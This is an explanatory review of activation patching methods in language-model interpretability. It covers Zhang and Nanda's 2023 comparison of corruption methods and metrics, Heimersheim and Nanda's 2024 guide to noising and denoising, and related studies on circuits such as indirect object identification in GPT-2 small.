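# Best practices for activation patching: the methodology papers of Fred Zhang, Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda

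## What activation patching is and how researchers used it before late 2023

Activation patching is a technique for finding out which parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. The researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of the numbers it computes (its activations), and copies them into a second run on a different input. If the output of the second run changes, the copied activations matter for whatever differs between the two inputs. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms a trained network has learned. Researchers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, though some reserve these names for particular variants.

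Two papers set out how to do activation patching well. Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares the common variants on the same tasks. Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) is a practical guide based on their experience with the method.

Fred Zhang was then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, and he did the work for the 2023 paper while interning at Google, according to a footnote in it. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Haofeng Fred Zhang* dates his doctorate in computer science to 2024. Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers and is listed on the first as "Independent". He had earlier worked at the AI company Anthropic, and in February 2023 the host of the podcast AXRP introduced him as an independent researcher about to join DeepMind. He now heads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability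 team, according to his *About Me* page. Stefan Heimersheim took a doctorate in astronomy at Cambridge before moving into interpretability. His profile at the research organisation FAR.AI, *Stefan Heimersheim*, lists him as working there until February 2026 and now at Google DeepMind.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding, and adds a second vector for the token's position. In GPT-2 small, the 12-layer OpenAI model in many of the experiments below, these vectors have 768 entries. From then on each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it:

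h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the residual stream at token i after layer l, a is what the layer's attention adds, and m is what its MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads; GPT-2 small has 12 in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. At each position, a head compares a "query" vector from that position with "key" vectors from the same position and all earlier ones, which gives each of these positions a weight. It then adds up their "value" vectors, scaled by the weights. Researchers refer to heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. The MLP is a small two-layer network that transforms the information at each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions.

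After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is therefore e³ (about 20) times as probable.

Interpretability researchers often try to find the circuit behind a model's behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads, neurons and embeddings, and whose edges are the interactions between them. It defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Activation patching helps researchers find the circuit's nodes.

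### Three runs and a sweep

Zhang and Nanda explain the procedure using prompts about two landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the researcher records the output.
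3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component, say one attention head, with the value saved from the clean run.

The third run is identical to the second up to the patch. After the patch, the later layers compute as usual on the altered residual stream. If the model now answers "Paris", that one activation was enough to make it answer the Colosseum prompt as if it were about the Eiffel Tower. Usually a single patch moves the output only part of the way toward that of the Eiffel Tower run, so the researcher measures how far it moved, which is called the patching effect.

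The older alternative is ablation, which in its simplest form sets the activation to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ablation is less precise because the activations encode many facts at once, such as that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component disturbs the output if the component matters for any of these facts, whereas a patch from a well-chosen second prompt changes only one of them.

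To localise a behaviour, the researcher repeats the patched run for each component being studied and plots the effects, typically as a grid of layers against heads. Covering every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per prompt pair, and many more if each token position is patched separately. Because exhaustive patching requires so many runs, Nanda proposed attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects quickly.

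### Corruptions and metrics

There are two common ways to produce the corrupted run. Symmetric token replacement (STR) swaps the key tokens for similar ones of the same length, as with the two landmarks. The lengths must match because patching copies an activation to the same position in the other prompt. Gaussian noise corruption (GN) keeps the original text and adds random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. GN needs no second prompt, so it is easy to apply to any sentence. But the noised input doesn't correspond to any actual text, and it has no correct answer of its own to compare with "Paris".

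Zhang and Nanda measure the effect with three metrics. The simplest is the probability of the correct answer, where the patching effect is P("Paris") in the patched run minus P("Paris") in the corrupted run. The second is the logit difference (LD), the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The third, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, takes in the whole output distribution:

KL(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ P_clean(t) × ln[P_clean(t) / P(t)]

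The sum is over all tokens t. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, so the patching effect is the corrupted run's divergence from the clean run minus the patched run's divergence from the clean run.

Logit differences vary a good deal between prompts, and researchers therefore usually normalise the effect:

normalised effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

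Suppose, with invented values, that the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is +3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The normalised effect is (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 3/6 = 0.5. A value of 1 would mean that the patch fully restored the clean behaviour, and 0 that it did nothing. If the logit difference in the patched run were −4, the effect would be −1/6, indicating a negative component, which lowers the model's performance on the task. The 0.5 needs careful interpretation because a logit difference of 0 only means that the two logits are equal, and a patch that merely removed the model's bias towards Rome would also give 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this problem.

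### Three early studies

The method came into language-model research from statistics. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a framework that separates the direct effect of a treatment from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. In their example, the intermediate variable is aspirin, which patients take for headaches caused by a drug and which also affects the disease being treated. In language models, they used neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables.

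They studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, an increase of about 92.6 times the original ratio. To measure how much of such an increase passed through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". They did the same with the weights of attention heads, using sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

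Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model stores facts. Their task, factual recall, consists of prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) should complete with "Seattle". They introduced Gaussian noise (GN) corruption for this study and applied it to the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts. Their metric was the probability of the correct answer, which the noise cut from 27.0% to 8.47% on average. They then restored clean activations and checked whether that probability recovered.

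Restoring a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time and plotted the result at the middle of the window. Each point on the plot therefore shows the joint effect of up to ten layers, though it can look like the effect of one. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring a window of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring a window of attention layers recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts while the model processes that token.

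Wang and colleagues shifted the aim from finding a location to finding a whole circuit. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". GPT-2 small does this well. Its logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Researchers still use the task as a test case, most recently in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which examines the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

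They created the corrupted input by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was repeated and the sentence had no single plausible answer. They also patched in the opposite direction from Meng and colleagues, putting corrupted activations into a clean run and looking for a drop in logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and its reverse denoising. They also refined the patch itself with path patching, in which the altered activation reaches only chosen later components. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

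Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and identified 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, with help from induction heads and previous token heads. S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name. Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) make the correct answer less likely. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%, because a seventh class, backup name mover heads, did the copying instead.

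The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when researchers replaced every other head's activation with its average. This is good faithfulness, but the account was incomplete, because a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the full model differ by as much as 3.09 logits.

| Study | Corruption | What the patch replaces | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Word swap ("nurse" to "man") | Neurons, or a head's attention weights | Ratio of two probabilities |
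| Meng and colleagues | Gaussian noise on the subject | Single residual-stream states, or windows of ten MLP or attention layers | Probability of the correct answer |
| Wang and colleagues | Three unrelated names | One head's output, along chosen paths | Logit difference |

These results are hard to compare directly. One study reports proportional changes in a ratio, another reports percentage points, and the third reports logits. Converting the units would not help much, because noise that obscures a subject poses a different problem for the model than a swap that replaces it with another. The studies also chose different components. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads, although knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. So when one study points to MLPs and another to heads, the difference may come from the tasks or the methods.

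The researchers checked some of their own choices. Vig and colleagues tried other metrics and found their results robust. Meng and colleagues varied the noise and saw similar patterns, provided the noise was strong enough. But nobody had compared the different corruptions and metrics on the same task, which Zhang and Nanda set out to do.

### Why a pair of prompts

By June 2023, Nanda had argued in *Attribution Patching* that a model is an enormous mass of different circuits and that any one prompt activates many of them. On an IOI sentence, some circuits detect that the text is English, some raise the scores of all names already mentioned, and some encode that "John" is a more common word than "Mary". To isolate the circuit that picks the right name, a researcher has to hold all of these constant.

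Using closely matched prompts helps filter out computation unrelated to the behavior being studied. If the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in which name is the indirect object, the shared circuits compute much the same thing in both runs, so copying their activations from one run to the other changes little. Measuring the logit difference removes more of the background, because a component that raises the logits for "John" and "Mary" equally doesn't affect the difference. What the experiment can find therefore depends on the choice of prompts. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation locates those that process the language.

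Nanda demonstrated this by patching the residual stream of GPT-2 small, one layer and position at a time. The clean prompt was "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the corrupted one had "Mary" as the giver. In the early layers, only the patch at the giver's name restored the clean answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved directly to the final token. The experiment traced where the information about the giver travels, but not what the model does with it on the way. The middle layers might pass on the information that the name is a duplicate, or they might pass on the name itself and leave the comparison to later layers. The experiment also could not show how the model recognises that the sentence calls for a name, because both prompts call for one.

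Nanda considered this narrowness a tradeoff of the method. Patching results are specific to the prompts used, and the IOI heads might behave quite differently on other text.

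## The 2023 study: how corruption methods and metrics change the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated patching experiments on five tasks from earlier research, varying the corruption method, the metric, the number of layers they patched at once and the tokens they corrupted. Nobody knows for certain which components carry out any of these tasks, so the comparisons mainly show how much a result depends on the settings. On some tasks, though, Zhang and Nanda could compare each variant's results with circuits that other researchers had worked out by more laborious methods.

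### Noise and token swaps on facts and arithmetic

Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' data to use symmetric token replacement (STR) on factual recall. One pair is about the sports that Honus Wagner (baseball) and Don Shula (football) played professionally. GPT-2 XL gives the correct answers an average probability of 49.0%. For Gaussian noise (GN), they added noise to every token of the subject's name. They then restored clean MLP activations at the last token of the name, five neighbouring layers at a time.

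With GN, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits Meng and colleagues' conclusion that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts, but with STR the peak almost disappeared. The GN peak was two to five times as high as the STR peak across window sizes, and the gap appeared with both probability and logit difference. STR alone would have given much weaker evidence that facts are located in those layers.

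To test arithmetic, Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, two solved examples and a third to complete. They corrupted the two numbers in the third example, either with noise or by swapping in other random numbers (STR), and patched one MLP layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, the STR results were up to four times as concentrated as the noise results. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same concentration. So researchers can't correct for the difference between methods by assuming that noise always exaggerates how concentrated the effect is.

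### Which heads each method finds

The IOI task allows a closer comparison, because Wang and colleagues had already described what the heads in its circuit do. In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", they call the first "John" S1, the second "John" S2 and "Mary" IO.

The duplicate token heads attend from S2 back to S1 and output S1's position. Induction heads supply the same signal by attending from S2 to the token just after S1, which they can find because previous token heads have copied information about S1 there. The S-inhibition heads then pass the signal to the name movers, which copy IO to the output. The signal carries both the position of the repeated name and the name itself, but the position matters more. The negative name movers attend to names like the name movers do, but lower the names' scores. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging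 limits the model's loss when its prediction is wrong.

Under STR, Zhang and Nanda replaced S2 with IO, so that "Mary" gives the book and the right answer becomes "John". Under GN, they added noise to S2's embedding. They patched each head of GPT-2 small in turn, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its average effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

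| Corruption of S2 | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| STR | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| STR | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| STR | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| GN | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| GN | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
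| GN | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

All six variants found the induction head 5.5 and the S-inhibition heads 7.9 and 8.6. Only GN found the duplicate token head 3.0, but with probability or KL divergence as the metric, it missed the name mover 9.9 and marked head 0.10 as harmful. Every head in the table belongs to Wang and colleagues' circuit, so no variant produced an outright false discovery. But all of them missed large parts of the circuit, including the name movers 9.6 and 10.0 and the S-inhibition head 7.3. Zhang and Nanda concluded that path patching and manual inspection are still necessary to recover the full circuit.

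The methods diverged further on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. STR replaced 45 with 01. Over 300 prompts, it identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4 by logit difference. Earlier studies had found the first four with more sophisticated methods. GN's plots were noisy and showed little structure. With GN, head 6.1 appeared harmful by logit difference but helpful by probability. Zhang and Nanda describe the heads found by the two methods as mostly disjoint. This slightly overstates the logit difference result, where three of the five STR heads also appear under GN.

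### Evidence that noise disrupts the model

Zhang and Nanda suspected that part of the gap arises because noise takes the model out of distribution. The model was not trained on noised embeddings, so its attention heads may stop working as they usually do. If they do, restoring one activation shows its effect in a malfunctioning model.

Zhang and Nanda found their first clue in head 0.10. Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps with the task by attending from S2 to S1 and signalling the repetition, yet GN marked it as harmful. Under noise, its usual attention pattern largely vanished, possibly because the head is in the first layer and receives the noised embedding directly.

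They then looked at the name movers, which gave IO an average attention of 0.58 on clean prompts. Under STR, these heads behaved as usual with the two names exchanged. Under GN, their attention to IO fell to 0.26, with 0.21 going to S1. This alone is weak evidence of a malfunction, because if noise hides the name at S2, the sentence no longer shows which name is repeated. Splitting attention between the two candidates is then reasonable.

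A further test is harder to explain this way. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which should give the name movers the information they need. Under STR, this brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04, a full recovery. Under GN, it reached only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. Something else in the noised run was apparently still interfering with them. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and do not claim that earlier results from noise are illusory. The attention measurements come from one task in one small model.

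### Unnatural states from ordinary prompts

STR avoids noised inputs, but a patched run still combines activations from two prompts, and the model may never produce that combination without patching. This risk is greater when researchers patch only part of a component's activation.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined patches along a single direction. If v is a vector of length 1, and p_A and p_B are the projections of the two activations on v, then patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

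patched activation = activation_B + (p_A − p_B) × v

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero. When the network runs on 1, its hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the variation in the first unit to make the second nonzero, which changes the output. This gives the false impression that the patch has found where the network stores its input.

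Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. Their IOI prompts differed only in the order of the first two names, so both were ordinary sentences. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way, and applied it to the hidden neurons of the MLP in layer 8. The patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output. Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Each MLP in this model has 3,072 hidden neurons and only 768 outputs, so many directions don't affect the output, and they could find a misleading one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

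A comparable removal weakened the effect of patching one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 much less. The patch reduced the logit difference by 140.7% before the removal, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and by 127.5% after it. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and using other methods to check what a direction does.

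Some of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed with this reading. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that natural activations vary partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may also rely on them. They also note that the MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this second point. They argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by nearly half is important even if it can't change the answer alone. The random-weights result supports Makelov and colleagues' caution more strongly, because random weights cannot contain a learned mechanism.

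Grant, Han and colleagues generalized this concern in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025, ICLR 2026), proving that patching individual coordinates, such as neurons, will eventually produce unnatural states for most shapes that the natural activations can form. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius r centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of an activation at (r, 0) with the second coordinate of one at (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle. The same reasoning extends to whole heads wherever the outputs of different heads vary together, but Grant and colleagues did not measure that case. They measured three other interventions in language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction (a version rebuilt from a few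 learned features), and a variant of DAS. All three left activations further from the natural distribution than natural activations were in a baseline comparison.

Such divergence can be harmless if later layers don't use it. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates a normally inactive pathway. They demonstrated this harmful kind only in small, hand-built networks. In one, adding the average difference between classes A and B to a class B input changed the answer to A, but only through a hidden unit that no natural input of either class activates. An experimenter would have concluded from this that the patch had found the network's usual mechanism. The result does support the claim that the patch changes the answer, but it doesn't show how the network normally reaches that answer. Grant and colleagues reduced the divergence in DAS with an extra training term that keeps patched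 activations close to natural ones, though they have no general way to identify the harmful cases.

Researchers have begun to build such checks into their work. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, flags patched activations that lie far from a component's usual range. It labels them pernicious if the patch's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output, a rule that will also mislabel large effects that are genuine. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that activations in Gemma 3 kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals after patching and other interventions. But 95% of natural pairs in the same study had a similarity of at least 0.997, so an activation with a similarity above 0.99 could still be unusual.

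### Why probability can miss harmful heads

The negative name mover 11.10 is missing from one row of the table above, the one for STR with probability. Zhang and Nanda attribute this to the limited range for negative effects. After the token swap, the model gives the original answer a probability of only 0.03. A patch can't push a probability below zero, so no head can have an effect lower than −0.03. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which puts the threshold for detecting a harmful head at 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it went undetected even though patching it removed almost three-quarters of the remaining probability.

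Under GN, the corrupted probability was 0.13, which left more room for it to fall, and the probability metric detected both negative heads. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, as Wang and colleagues had done, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. The probability metric then missed both negative heads, while logit difference still detected them.

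This explanation doesn't cover every miss. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S1 and IO instead of S2, probability missed both negative heads even under GN. KL divergence also missed them under both corruption methods, even though it has no comparable limit and a patched run's divergence from the clean run can keep growing. Only logit difference found them. The paper doesn't explain the KL result, so relying on KL divergence to find negative components would be unsafe.

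The metric also affects where a fact seems to be stored. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs at every token of the factual prompts and computed the ratio of the total effect at the subject's last token to that at its middle tokens. Under STR, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. Under GN, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the last token mattered less than the middle ones when measured by logit difference. Meng and colleagues' emphasis on the last token therefore depends partly on their use of probability.

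Dividing by a probability can also distort results. In an earlier 2023 study of arithmetic in GPT-J, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan used a metric that divides the increase in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. Under STR, this denominator is usually tiny. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very pronounced peak that the metric gives and found that the small denominator magnified the differences between layers.

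### Patching several layers at once

Meng and colleagues found their peak by patching windows of ten layers. To see how patching layers together affects the result, Zhang and Nanda patched each MLP layer separately and added up the effects within each window. For a window of five centred on layer 4, for example, they summed the effects of layers 2 to 6. If the layers acted independently, this sum would match the effect of patching them together.

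The original study used GN and probability. With those settings, joint patching gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Other combinations of metric and corruption typically showed a gap of at least 20%. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons. A window of clean activations may block corrupted information from flowing between the layers inside it, which a single patch can't do. The layers may also perform a computation together that none of them can perform alone. The comparison can't show whether the high peak reflects this joint computation in the model or is a by-product of the experiment blocking corrupted information.

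### Choosing which tokens to corrupt

Zhang and Nanda found the missing name movers by corrupting different tokens. They left S2 unchanged and either replaced S1 and IO with two random names or added noise to both. Five of the six combinations of method and metric then detected all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), while STR with probability detected only 9.9. None of the combinations detected any S-inhibition heads.

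The two corruptions remove different information. Replacing S2 with IO keeps the same two names at the start of the sentence but changes which one is repeated, so the experiment highlights heads that process the repetition. Replacing S1 and IO changes the names but not their positions, so it highlights the heads that copy a name to the output. Each experiment found a part of the circuit that the other largely missed. A head that shows no effect may therefore be unimportant, or it may process information that is the same in both prompts.

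### Recommendations and limits

Zhang and Nanda recommend symmetric token replacement (STR) whenever possible, and would use Gaussian noising (GN) only if no similar tokens exist or the prompts cannot be aligned. They prefer logit difference as the metric and generally advise against probability, but consider KL divergence reasonable for circuit discovery. Their results from corrupting the first mention of the subject (S1) and the indirect object (IO) give less support to using KL divergence. They advise patching single layers first, and patching windows of adjacent layers only if the individual effects are small. If a prompt has several important tokens, they suggest corrupting different ones in turn.

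Zhang and Nanda tested only decoder-only models (which generate text from left to right) with at most 6 billion parameters. All of their experiments used denoising, and they left a comparison with noising to future work.

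## The 2024 guide: what a patching result shows

The guide by Heimersheim and Nanda is mostly about what a researcher can conclude from a patching result. Its advice rests on their experience and on reasoning that the reader can check, because the guide contains only some invented circuits and one illustrative run on GPT-2 medium, with no systematic experiment. It began as a document called "Everything Activation Patching", which they shared in July 2023 with scholars of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

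### Exploring and confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory from confirmatory patching. In exploratory patching, the researcher doesn't yet know the circuit and patches one component at a time across the model to get ideas about it. In confirmatory patching, the researcher has a proposed circuit and patches many components at once, typically corrupting everything outside the circuit to see whether the behaviour persists.

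For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda advise first patching the whole residual stream at each layer and position, which shows roughly where the relevant information is. The researcher then patches the outputs of attention heads and MLPs, perhaps single neurons, and finally individual paths. Path patching limits a patch to chosen later components, so it can distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or A may affect the output directly while B takes A's output as input and amplifies or partly cancels A's effect. Patching only the direct path from A to the output changes the output only in the second case.

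Path patching can also be used to confirm a hypothesis, and an account that names the right heads can still do poorly on this test. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) examined induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. These heads continue repeated text. If "Nathan" has already appeared, they make "athan" likely after a second "N". In the standard account, the head's query comes from the current token, its key from a previous token head, and its value from the token to be copied. The researchers kept the real text on those paths, fed random other text into every other path leading to the induction heads, and measured the change in the model's loss (its prediction error). On their scale, 0% means the account does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% means no change in loss on any example. The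 standard account scored 28.2%. The researchers then refined it, mainly by letting the same tokens also reach the induction heads through other first-layer heads. This raised the score to 48.6%, which still leaves out about half of what the heads respond to.

### What the corrupted prompt traces

A patch can only reveal components that behave differently on the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with corruptions of the IOI prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Four of them are:

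| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | The name of the indirect object | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which of the two names is the indirect object | The indirect object's name and position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer, but not its position | The indirect object's name only |
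| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Whether a name is repeated at all |

The choice of corruption can hide a large part of a circuit. The S-inhibition heads steer attention mainly by signalling the position of the repeated name. In the third corruption the repeated name still comes first, so this signal should be nearly the same in both runs, and patching would mostly fail to detect it.

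Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploration, because they narrow down what each component tracks. Small changes also help with denoising, which otherwise often finds too little, because restoring one component is more likely to repair the behaviour when the corruption has broken fewer things. They recommend a wide range of prompts, varying everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle, to confirm the circuit.

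### Noising and denoising

If patching clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) restores the behaviour, Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that those activations were sufficient for it. If patching corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) breaks the behaviour, they conclude that the overwritten activations were necessary to maintain it. Researchers still use this interpretation, for example in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

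Patching in the two directions can identify different components. The guide shows why with its simplest example, in which components A and B feed a third, C, and only C affects the output. All three have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Patch | If C = A AND B | If C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A (B stays at 1) | C = 0, behaviour breaks | C = 1, no change |
| Denoise A (B stays at 0) | C = 0, no change | C = 1, behaviour returns |

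Patching B gives the same results as patching A, and patching C directly always has an effect. With the AND gate, noising therefore finds A, B and C, while denoising finds only C. With the OR gate, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C. (The guide's paragraph on the OR gate twice has "denoising" where "noising" is logically correct.) In a transformer, an AND gate can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR gate when parallel heads do the same job.

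A component can therefore belong to a circuit without being necessary. In the OR case the model uses A, but noising A alone has no effect because B is enough. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows their standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing one rock at a time reveals no cause. Mueller endorses the guide's advice to patch in both directions. He also cautions that nobody had yet demonstrated such exact redundancy in a large language model, where the effects of parallel components more often add up and so can be detected individually.

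### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda work through a slightly larger invented circuit, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Head 0.0 copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". Neuron 42 in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random English words.

Noising finds all four components, because corrupting either embedding, the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the head's output alone has no effect because the neuron still lacks "Peace", and denoising only the embedding of "Peace" as an input to the neuron has no effect because "Nobel" is still missing. Denoising the neuron restores "Prize" completely.

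Denoising alone doesn't show that the neuron is the only component that matters. Its saved activation comes from a run in which every earlier component was clean, so the patch includes their effects without revealing that they contributed. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising finds a cross-section of a circuit, meaning a set of components that all the relevant information passes through. If one chain runs from A to B to C, another from D to E to F, and the output needs both C and F, then restoring B and E together is enough to restore the output, but that experiment doesn't reveal that A, C, D and F are also in the circuit.

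Path patching shows how the components connect. Denoising two paths at once, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, restores the answer. A researcher can also noise every path except those two and the one from the head to the neuron, and the model still gives the answer. The two denoised paths are a cross-section of the circuit, and the three paths that must stay clean make up the whole circuit.

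Neither experiment proves what information a path carries. To test that, the researcher can patch the important paths as well, using prompts that share only the relevant word with the original. The path through the head gets its activation from a prompt with "Nobel" followed by a random word, and the direct path to the neuron gets its activation from a prompt with a random word followed by "Peace". If the model still predicts "Prize", the paths needed nothing else from the original prompt. This is essentially causal scrubbing, a confirmatory method that Redwood Research published in 2022.

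### Sorting connections into gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the asymmetry to classify the connections (edges) in a circuit. To AND and OR gates they added a third type, the ADDER gate, in which C = A + B and each input contributes separately. Noising and denoising can both find ADDER edges, so an edge that both find should belong to an ADDER gate. An edge that only noising finds should belong to an AND gate, and an edge that only denoising finds should belong to an OR gate.

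They tested these labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using three automated circuit discovery methods. The results roughly matched the theory's predictions. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, removing one OR edge did little, and removing two ADDER edges did clearly more than removing one.

Chen and colleagues then ran each discovery method in both directions on three tasks: IOI, greater-than and syntactic agreement. They compared the combined circuits with noising-only circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits from the model damaged performance more, which suggests that fewer backup routes remained outside them. The combined circuits also varied less across 30 random seeds on IOI. At 1,000 edges, noising-only circuits differed from one another by about 90 more edges than combined circuits did with EdgePruning, which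 learns which edges to keep, and by about 22 more with ACDC, which tests edges one after another. This fits the theory, because a method that needs only one edge of an OR gate will pick one more or less arbitrarily.

Combined circuits were about as faithful as noising-only circuits, meaning they reproduced the model's behaviour about as well, and both did better than denoising-only ones. This is expected, since a faithful circuit can omit one side of an OR gate, but it means that researchers have little reason to run both directions if they go by the usual faithfulness score. Adding denoising clearly helped only with EAP, a gradient-based method that misses OR gates entirely because it estimates each edge's effect with all the others intact.

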